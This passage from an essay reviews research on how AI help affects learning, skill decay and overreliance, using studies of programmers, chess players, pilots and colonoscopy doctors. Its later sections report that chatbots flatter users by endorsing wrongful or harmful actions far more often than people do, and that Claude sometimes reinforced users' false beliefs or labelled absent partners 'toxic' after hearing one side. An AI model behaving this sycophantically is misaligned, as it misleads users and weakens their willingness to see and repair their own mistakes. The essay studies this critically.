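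But the remaining 12%, who had access to GPT-5 and said they hadn't used it, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that had never had access. Neither group had help from AI, so the assistant can't explain the difference. The people who turned down an easy answer were probably more able or more determined in ways that didn't show up on three simple fractions, and the same may be true to some extent of the people who asked for hints.

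### Missed errors, missed effort or impatience

At least three explanations could account for what people lost in these trials:

- **Missed errors.** The AI prevented mistakes that people would have learned from.
- **Missed effort.** People didn't work through the problems, so they had less practice at thinking about them.
- **Impatience.** After getting answers in seconds, people felt that ordinary work took too long and stopped trying.

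The effects of effort, mistakes and time on unaided skill are hard to tell apart, because someone who works hard on a problem alone will also make more mistakes and spend more time on it.

The error counts in Shen and Tamkin's study favour missed errors as the explanation, and so does some evidence from outside the trials. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed data on 52,000 users of an online chess platform. Players' later performance improved when they asked an AI for feedback on games that had gone badly, but got worse when they asked about games that had gone well. They were far more likely to ask after a success, which fits the evidence that people tend to avoid examining their failures. But the players decided when to ask, so the study can't establish that the feedback caused the changes in performance.

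However, people don't seem to learn just by running into errors. The four programmers who repeatedly asked GPT-4o to check or fix their code had problems to deal with, yet they scored lowest on the quiz, at 24%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood probably met few errors, and they scored highest. With groups this small, one unusual person could change the result. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people learn by working out what an error means, and learn little when something else fixes it for them.

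*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on effort. In the experiment, 124 people worked on logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles with or without access to help, and then worked alone again. The help came from a simulated assistant, not a language model. Each request revealed one object's position, and the assistant was always right. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

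Wu and colleagues randomised the price of help, but people chose whether to use it. The randomised comparison gave weak results. People with cheap help made twice as many requests on average. Their speed at placing objects correctly improved by 1.32 objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for people with no access to help. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Once help was removed, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had help.

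The comparison between people who did and didn't ask for help is less reliable because participants chose whether to ask. In the last phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and everyone else placed 3.86. Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's final speed from their speed in the middle phase. Their prediction was 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for the others. The overestimate was in a statistical forecast, so it doesn't show that the participants were overconfident. But a manager who judged a trainee by work done with an assistant could similarly overestimate the trainee's unaided skill.

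To study effort, the researchers measured how much of the middle phase each person spent working alone before asking for help, which they called the solo share. They then estimated how each person's underlying skill had changed:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i] = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta_i + \alpha_{\text{solo}}\,\text{Solo}_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in person $i$'s skill, $\theta_i$ is their skill at the start, and $\text{Solo}_i$ is their solo share. The researchers estimated the $\alpha$ terms from the data. Their estimate for solo share, $\alpha_{\text{solo}}$, was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so the association was positive but only just distinguishable from zero. An extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster answers.

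When Wu and colleagues replaced the solo share with the number of requests, the association disappeared. A person who thought for two minutes and then asked for three hints may therefore have learned more than someone who asked for three hints straight away. Everyone saw the correct solution after each puzzle, so people who relied on hints could still find the faults in any reasoning they had done. This suggests that they more likely learned less because they put in less effort than because they missed the chance to learn from errors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who worked longer alone may also have made more wrong attempts, and may have been more determined to begin with.

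Effort here has to mean thinking, not just time or trouble. In Shen and Tamkin's study, some programmers retyped the assistant's code and others pasted it. Retyping took longer, but the programmers who did it scored no better on the quiz.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people skipped problems out of impatience. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels like more effort than it used to. If so, the effect could reinforce itself, since someone who finds unaided work tiresome will ask for help again. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and give up because they underestimate themselves. They tested neither explanation. A fairly simple test of the first would be to ask people how long they expect the next problem to take. It would support the explanation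 if people who had just lost access to an AI gave shorter estimates, and those with the shortest estimates skipped the most problems.

Impatience might explain why someone would skip a fraction problem, but it doesn't readily explain why programmers who sat the whole quiz knew less about Trio, or why chess players still played worse several weeks after losing the button. Missed effort seems to explain the results best, with errors helping mainly when people work out for themselves what went wrong. It also fits the school trial, where the tutoring version left pupils something to work out, and the chess experiment, where the damage came from positions the player could have solved. Research on productive failure and desirable difficulties would predict much the same.

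If this is right, the trials are weaker evidence about silent prevention than they first seem. A programmer who has GPT-4o write her code does less of the work, whereas the man with the overdraft assistant still makes his own spending decisions and is spared only the errors. None of these trials tested an assistant like his.

### Small groups, short sessions and changing tools

The most detailed results come from small groups. Shen and Tamkin's overall comparison had 26 people in each group, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. They also described six patterns of use, none of which included more than seven people. The school trial and Liu and colleagues' experiments were much larger.

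Most of the sessions were also short. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have faded later that day. They paid participants a flat fee of about $3. A commenter on Glessmer's post objected to a study of this design, arguing that people who lose an AI without warning and earn no more by thinking have little reason to carry on. The fee alone can't explain the result, because people who had never had AI received the same fee and skipped fewer problems. But annoyance at losing the assistant, which usually passes, could explain some of it.

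The chess experiment lasted 12 weeks and still found a gap some weeks later, so the effect is harder to dismiss as a temporary change in mood. Research on longer use of chatbots is less rigorous. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a comparison between students who had started using AI and students who hadn't yet. Six months after starting, students' homework scores were 18% higher and they spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full decline in scores on university-style entrance exams took about two years to appear. Because nobody assigned these students to use AI, something else, such as falling interest in school, could have led some of them both to start using it and to do worse in exams.

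It isn't certain that longer use makes things worse. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies of university students, found no statistically significant difference in effects between shorter and longer programmes, between types of test, or between versions of the AI models. Differences may still exist, since a meta-analysis can easily miss them when studies vary in many other ways.

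A more basic objection is that the tests favoured people who had practised without AI. Participants who solved fractions alone for ten minutes had practised exactly what the final problems required, while those with GPT-5 had practised something else. If a programmer will always have an assistant at work, how well she works with it matters more, and none of these trials measured that at the end. Shen and Tamkin partly answer this objection. They tested code reading and fault finding because people who supervise an AI need those skills to notice when it is wrong. Testing people alone is clearly fair for a chess player who competes without a computer, or a pupil who needs fractions to learn algebra.

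The tools have also changed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already old when some of these results appeared, and both answered in a chat window, so users had to decide what to ask and what to do with the reply. Coding agents can now write, run and correct code, which leaves the user less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with such agents, partly because composing a question makes a person think about the task. They didn't test this, and an agent could also explain its work as it goes. Their participants and the pupils in Turkey were also learning something new, so the results don't show whether experts lose skills they already have.

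### Regretting the help itself

Nine of the programmers who had used GPT-4o left comments, and five of them expressed something like regret about relying on it. One wrote "I feel like I got lazy" and admitted reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another wished they had taken the time to understand the assistant's explanations, and a third wished they had paid more attention to Trio's syntax. A fourth would have liked to go into more depth. The fifth said they had wanted to understand Trio, but the time limit made them rush to produce working code.

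That last comment points to a weakness of the study. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150, so people who delegated their coding were following the instructions. Only one programmer used the word "lazy", so it would be wrong to say that the programmers generally felt that way.

The programmers made all of these comments after the quiz, when they had just found that they couldn't answer some questions about code they had recently submitted. Without the quiz, they might have remembered a pleasant half-hour in which the program worked. People in both groups said they had enjoyed the task, though those with the assistant thought they had learned less.

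When an assistant is trained on reported regret, the timing of the survey matters. Users would probably have reported little regret about the help before the quiz and more after it. Training on the later reports could teach an assistant to explain its code or to leave some of the work to the user.

The chess players knew what they were losing without being tested. One told the researchers that "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", and another said "I want to think for myself, not use the button." Many reported that pressing it made a win feel like less of an achievement. Glessmer notes that when the researchers asked players with the button what kind of training they would choose in future, the most common answer, from 40% of them, was "no tips". She takes this to mean that they wanted to be free of the temptation. But players who gave that answer were also rejecting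 the alerts, which gave nothing away, so some may have just been tired of being interrupted.

Yet these players kept pressing the button more and more often. They knew it was harming them and disliked how it felt, which, according to most accounts of regret, should have helped them stop. Perhaps it didn't because the harm was spread over weeks, while the relief of seeing the best move was immediate. Unlike a man whose card fails at a supermarket, who has one clear mistake to regret, a player who presses the button 11 times in a game can't point to anything he lost from a single press.

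Some people find AI help hard to resist even when told not to use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the next pilot, which gave clearer instructions.

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents an economic model in which it can be rational to want an option removed, even one a person could ignore. A researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a longer one with a larger, later reward. AI makes success more likely for someone with little skill, but it also prevents them from learning by doing the work. If the immediate reward is tempting and self-control takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it, because they have to keep resisting it. It can also tempt them into the short project. Under some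 conditions in the model, though, people acquire more skill when AI is available.

If the chess players were in this position, an assistant that based its design on their regret would let them switch the button off before a game, whereas one that based it on their clicks would make the button easier to reach.

PsyPost reports that pupils in Turkey who had used the plain chatbot believed they had learned as much as their classmates, although they did worse in the exam. Those who had used the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better than the others, but they had only done as well. If a developer had asked these pupils whether they regretted using the AI, most would have had no reason to say yes, and the plain chatbot might have looked harmless even though it lowered its users' grades.

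## Overreliance on automation and the loss of practised skill

People can also lose a skill they already have if a machine does the work for long enough. The trials with programmers and pupils couldn't test this, so most of the evidence comes from industrial plants, cockpits and hospitals.

Suppose the man with the overdraft assistant has an older sister who has managed her own money carefully for ten years. She knows roughly what is in her account, looks ahead to the next few bills, and notices when a shop charges her twice. If she switches on the same assistant, she might forget how to do these things, which her brother might never learn to do.

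Overreliance means accepting a system's help or output when one's own judgement or practice would have served better. The sister is overrelying on the assistant if it misses a double charge that she would once have caught, but not just because she stops checking her balance every morning.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant leaves operators with the hardest part of their old job and takes away the practice that prepared them for it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they think people are unreliable. Operators keep the rest, which usually means watching the equipment and taking over when something goes wrong.

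Physical skills fade first in their finer details, such as timing. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. An odd reading is then hard to interpret, because it could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own misjudged adjustment.

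Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using what they know and getting feedback on whether it worked. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

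She also warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Similarly, if the sister's rent rises and the overdraft assistant covers the difference from her savings each month, her current account will look normal until the savings run out.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. It mainly concerns operators who may have minutes or seconds to act, whereas the sister would usually have days.

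### Why people stop checking

People can fail to check automation in two ways. Complacency is monitoring a system too little and so missing a problem it doesn't report. Automation bias is favouring a system's advice over other evidence, even when the advice is wrong. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied both by having a reliable aid fail for the first time. The failure revealed complacency when the aid gave no advice and triggered automation bias when its advice was wrong.

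The sister would be complacent if the assistant failed to flag a double charge and she never looked at her statement. She would show automation bias if it told her she could afford a car loan and she believed it even though her payslip showed otherwise. Experts make such mistakes too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes clinicians who abandoned correct judgements after an AI gave them wrong advice.

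In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency is therefore partly a reasonable way to divide attention. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, likewise note that relying on a system can improve performance when the user's trust is justified. They cite reviews suggesting that automation does busy people more harm than good once its accuracy falls below about 70%. Some people kept relying on systems so inaccurate that they would have done better without them.

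A very reliable system is harder to keep checking, because the person checking almost never finds a fault. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

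Suppose an assistant gets 100 out of every 1,000 payments wrong, and its wary user catches 90 of these mistakes and misses ten. A better assistant gets only ten payments wrong, but the user has mostly stopped checking, so she catches two and misses eight. The new assistant makes a tenth as many mistakes, yet she is only slightly better protected, although she has saved herself a lot of checking. She also gets much less practice, because she catches two mistakes instead of 90.

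Complacency and automation bias differ from loss of skill. As Macnamara and colleagues point out, both disappear once the automation is gone, while a lost skill does not come back at once. But a person who stops checking also stops practising, so complacency and automation bias can lead to loss of skill.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different amounts of automation, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

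The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off. When the pilots had to fly this way, they made few serious errors, and the difference from fully automatic flight was not statistically significant in the phases the researchers compared.

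Navigation was more difficult. None of the pilots still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which follows the planned route automatically. When they had to do it in the simulator, they made these errors:

| Task | Pilots who went wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
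| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next, even with a chart in front of them.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings that normally identify the fault. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem,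 while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar faults.

The pilots' attention may explain some of this. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when navigating with the computer and 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors ($r = 0.56$, which accounts for about 30% of the variation). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their navigation skills by following what the computer is doing, and may lose them if they think about other things instead.

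The study can't establish how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. People whose minds wander might make more errors anyway. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the situation had deteriorated.

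If managing money works similarly, after five years with the assistant the sister will still know how to transfer £200. She is more likely to have lost the habit that prevented overdrafts, which was thinking ahead to next week's bills.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

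At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. It then switched on or off automatically, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the roughly three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

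This was an observational study. After the centres introduced AI, they assigned it by date, but nobody randomised the comparison between before and after. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that the season, other differences between patients or an existing trend could explain the result. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI.

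The researchers included only doctors who had worked in both periods and calculated a rate for each, so The Week's *‘Deskilling’* is mistaken in repeating the criticism that they did not evaluate individual doctors. Most of these rates fell. But the two periods together covered only about six months, so the study can't show whether the doctors later recovered or got worse.

A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across:

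| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Their later rate of 36.3% was still higher than their rate before AI, but most of that gain came from a change in who was doing the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before AI and only 56 of the 476 after it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared. Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse at the end than at the beginning and three did better.

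Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. It would be surprising if doctors with almost 28 years' experience forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less thoroughly because they were used to a tool that pointed growths out. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had AI. If the Polish doctors were searching less thoroughly, their habits had changed more than their skill had declined, and they could probably change those habits back.

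The two studies may also agree more than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods. If doctors there missed mainly small growths, a study that counted only larger polyps might not have detected the change.

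### How good results hide the loss

Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts may not realise that their skills are declining. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on this, but the reasoning is plausible. Someone who hasn't spoken French for ten years knows they haven't practised. But a surgeon who uses an AI assistant still operates every week, and the operations go well. Because she never has to work without help, she may not ask how well she would choose a technique or find her way around unfamiliar anatomy on her own.

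She gets no warning from regret, because nothing has gone wrong, and she might even take her good results as evidence that she is as skilled as ever. The sister could make the same mistake after five years without an overdraft. She would have more reason to than her brother, since she did manage without help for ten years.

In some jobs, errors are hard to notice even when the system is off. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma sees an apparently healthy bowel, and if cancer develops years later, the doctor may never hear about it. Researchers discovered the fall in adenoma detection in Poland by going back through the records and counting. A pilot who flies too slowly gets an immediate stall warning, but he first has to be flying without the automation's help.

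### Particular skills and general abilities

Some people fear that relying on AI will make them less intelligent in general. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which people use in almost everything they do. People need practice to acquire and keep skills, so Cash and colleagues expect that handing a task entirely to AI will weaken the skill of doing it.

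Some researchers think basic abilities, such as working memory, are less vulnerable than practised skills. Their main evidence is research on brain training, in which people improve at the exercises they practise but show little improvement on other tasks. If years of effort can hardly raise a person's working memory, using a chatbot seems unlikely to lower it much.

This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because some things are easier to lower than to raise. A well-rested person gains little from an extra hour in bed but thinks less clearly after a night without sleep. Cash and colleagues mention that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether relying on AI for decades, or in early childhood, could have similar effects. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) drew on more than 500 studies of digital technology in general for *A Review of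 the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, but they still call it a hypothesis that generative AI erodes higher mental abilities.

Self-correction may belong partly to each category. To see that a bill is wrong, the sister needs to know what it should be, and that knowledge belongs to a particular skill. She also needs to be willing to doubt herself and look again, which might carry over from one task to another. Cash and colleagues list effects on people's awareness of their own thinking, and on their willingness to think, among the open questions. The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that people get worse at catching mistakes in a task they have handed over, but very little to the broader claim that they get worse at correcting themselves in the rest of their lives.

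### If help is always available

One reply is that a lost skill doesn't matter if the machine is better and always there. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. A patient would presumably prefer the examination more likely to find a growth, even if the doctor had become a little worse at working without AI.

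We can make the reply more precise. Let $f$ be the share of occasions on which help is available. Let $G$ be how much better the person does with help than they used to do alone, and $L$ how much worse they now do without it. If all occasions matter equally, the help improves results overall when

$$fG > (1-f)L$$

Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the gain with AI, $G$, is 8.1 points and the loss without it, $L$, is the 6 points seen in Poland, AI improves detection overall as long as doctors have it for more than about 43% of examinations.

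But those trials compared doctors with and without AI at the same time. If the doctors working without it had already become worse from using it on other days, part of the 8.1 points only made up for that loss. If they had lost the full 6 points, $G$ would be only 2.1, and doctors would need AI for more than 74% of examinations. These figures are rough because the gain and the loss come from different groups of doctors. For the experienced doctors in Norway, $G$ was about zero, although experienced doctors in the Danish trial gained a lot from the same brand of tool.

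*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more polyps of a usually harmless kind, and that it is still unclear whether finding more very small polyps saves lives. This uncertainty weakens the case for the tool, but also makes the fall in unaided detection less alarming.

The reply is strongest when help is nearly always available, does the job better than the person did, and causes little damage when it fails. The sister's assistant may well meet these conditions. If it stopped working for a weekend, she might pay a fee or two, and she could probably relearn her old habits faster than she first learned them. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to keep up a skill if AI becomes close to perfect at the task in nearly all circumstances.

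Outages and job changes lower $f$. The Week quotes a New York Times report that not every health system has such tools, so a doctor used to AI might have to work without it for a new employer. An organisation can partly prepare for this by keeping a backup or giving people time to practise. According to Macnamara and colleagues, the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots regularly use their manual skills after a rise in near misses and other signs that those skills were declining.

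Unusual cases are a more serious problem, because they break the assumption that all occasions matter equally. If the autopilot works on 99.9% of flights and disconnects on the rest because the airspeed readings have failed, the pilots get the aircraft back when it is hardest to fly. Even a small $1-f$ can then outweigh a large gain. Macnamara and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a new virus or an unusual injury may not resemble anything in the data used to train the AI. For the sister, the unusual case might be a divorce or a sudden loss of income that the assistant's usual transfers can't fix.

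Many people also have to supervise the system that replaced their work. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, described two sides of the argument. Some people ask why lost skill matters if doctors find more cancer, while others respond that a biased AI working unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas alone would struggle to notice that the AI was missing them in one group of patients.

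Even people who keep the skill may not be able to supervise the computer. Bainbridge noted that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. If the computer considers more information than a person can follow, the operator can tell only whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Regular practice would help the sister take over her own bills when the assistant failed, but to judge its decisions while it was working, she would also need to see what it had moved and why.

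## Personal conflicts and false beliefs, where reassurance can hide a mistake

Suppose the man with the overdraft assistant promised to help his sister move house. An hour before the move, a friend offered him a football ticket, so he told his sister he was ill and went to the match. She carried her boxes upstairs alone, saw a photo of him in the crowd, and stopped answering his messages. That evening he asked a chatbot whether he had really done anything wrong.

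It is too late to prevent this mistake, and he hasn't lost any skill through lack of practice. But the chatbot's answer can affect whether he recognises the mistake, which he has to do before he will apologise or be more careful about his next promise. Nothing shows him that he let his sister down as clearly as a bank balance would show that he had overspent, so he has to learn it from her, from his own conscience or from someone he asks. Since his sister isn't speaking to him, the chatbot's opinion may influence him a lot.

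### How often chatbots approve

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, measured how often language models approve of what people do. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Those tests miss a good deal of flattery, including replies that contradict users while approving of them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

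The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the user's action. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also endorsed 51% of the actions in 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the forum's readers had judged all the posters to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

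The paper's main figure is that models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human approval rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models approved in about 87% of the advice cases. But the rates leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it probably endorsed about one in ten of the 6,560.

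The approval can sound reasonable. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. According to Stanford (2026), models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and suggested that he genuinely wanted to understand the relationship.

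Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they compared the models with paid online judges instead of Reddit readers. But in their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng, they accept that any single human comparison is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of criticism from each. The models have also changed since the tests. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of models to the next, although it has not disappeared.

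### What approval does to someone in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum in which readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

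Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or by changing their own behaviour. People who had received approval differed from those who had received criticism as follows:

| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
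| Willingness to repair | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the real conflicts, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. They may have been smaller because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels, but they are still noticeable after one short conversation.

People also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot's competence and integrity more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its approval. People trusted a reply more when they were told it came from a human rather than an AI, but this made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their judgement of the conflict.

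Most of these results are about intentions. The evidence closest to behaviour came from letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This analysis was exploratory, and apologising in a letter for researchers is much easier than apologising to the person directly. Participants also answered straight after reading the reply or finishing the chat, so the effect might have worn off once they spoke to a friend or to the person they had quarrelled with.

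Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can undermine people's capacity for self-correction. Their data support a narrower claim, that a chatbot's approval makes people less inclined to see and repair a fault in the conflict they have just discussed. To show that people lose the capacity, researchers would have to study how the same people handle later conflicts without a chatbot.

The experiments also lacked a neutral group. They compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much the approving chatbot raised people's confidence and how much the critical one lowered it. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If that is common, a chatbot that avoids judging the man's lie may leave him thinking he did nothing wrong.

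It also isn't always bad for someone to feel less willing to make amends. In the real conflicts, the chatbot was given only one side, and some participants may well have been in the right. For example, a woman who has stopped lending money to a brother who never repays it doesn't owe him an apology. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because independent readers had judged the person to be at fault.

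The experiments did not measure regret, but they suggest how approval could prevent it. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. To regret going to the match, the man has to feel responsible for what happened and imagine how the day would have gone if he had kept his promise. He is less likely to do either if the reply discusses only how tired he was and doesn't mention his sister on the stairs with her boxes.

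### What the Claude conversations contained

These experiments controlled what the chatbot said, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small language model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then gave each remaining conversation three ratings, from "none" to "severe", for how much it could distort the user's beliefs, how much the user was handing over moral judgements, and how much they were handing over important personal decisions. If any rating was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the user had actually come to believe something false or acted against their own values. Finally, it summarised groups of similar conversations so the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

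Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

When Claude seemed likely to distort someone's beliefs, it usually agreed with what they already suspected, and much less often invented something. These beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In some conversations about partners, Claude called the absent person "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. Users generally asked for these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answers. If the man's chatbot told him that his sister was selfish, it would probably be because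 he had hinted at it first.

Conversations like these received above-average ratings overall. Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were therefore low only when users had noticed the mistake.

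Users seem to prefer replies that take over their judgement, but Anthropic's training may not have rewarded such replies to the same extent. The researchers tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude by having it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented requests. The replies it picked were about as likely as average to take over the user's judgement, so it did little to encourage or discourage them.

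### Harm that nobody regrets

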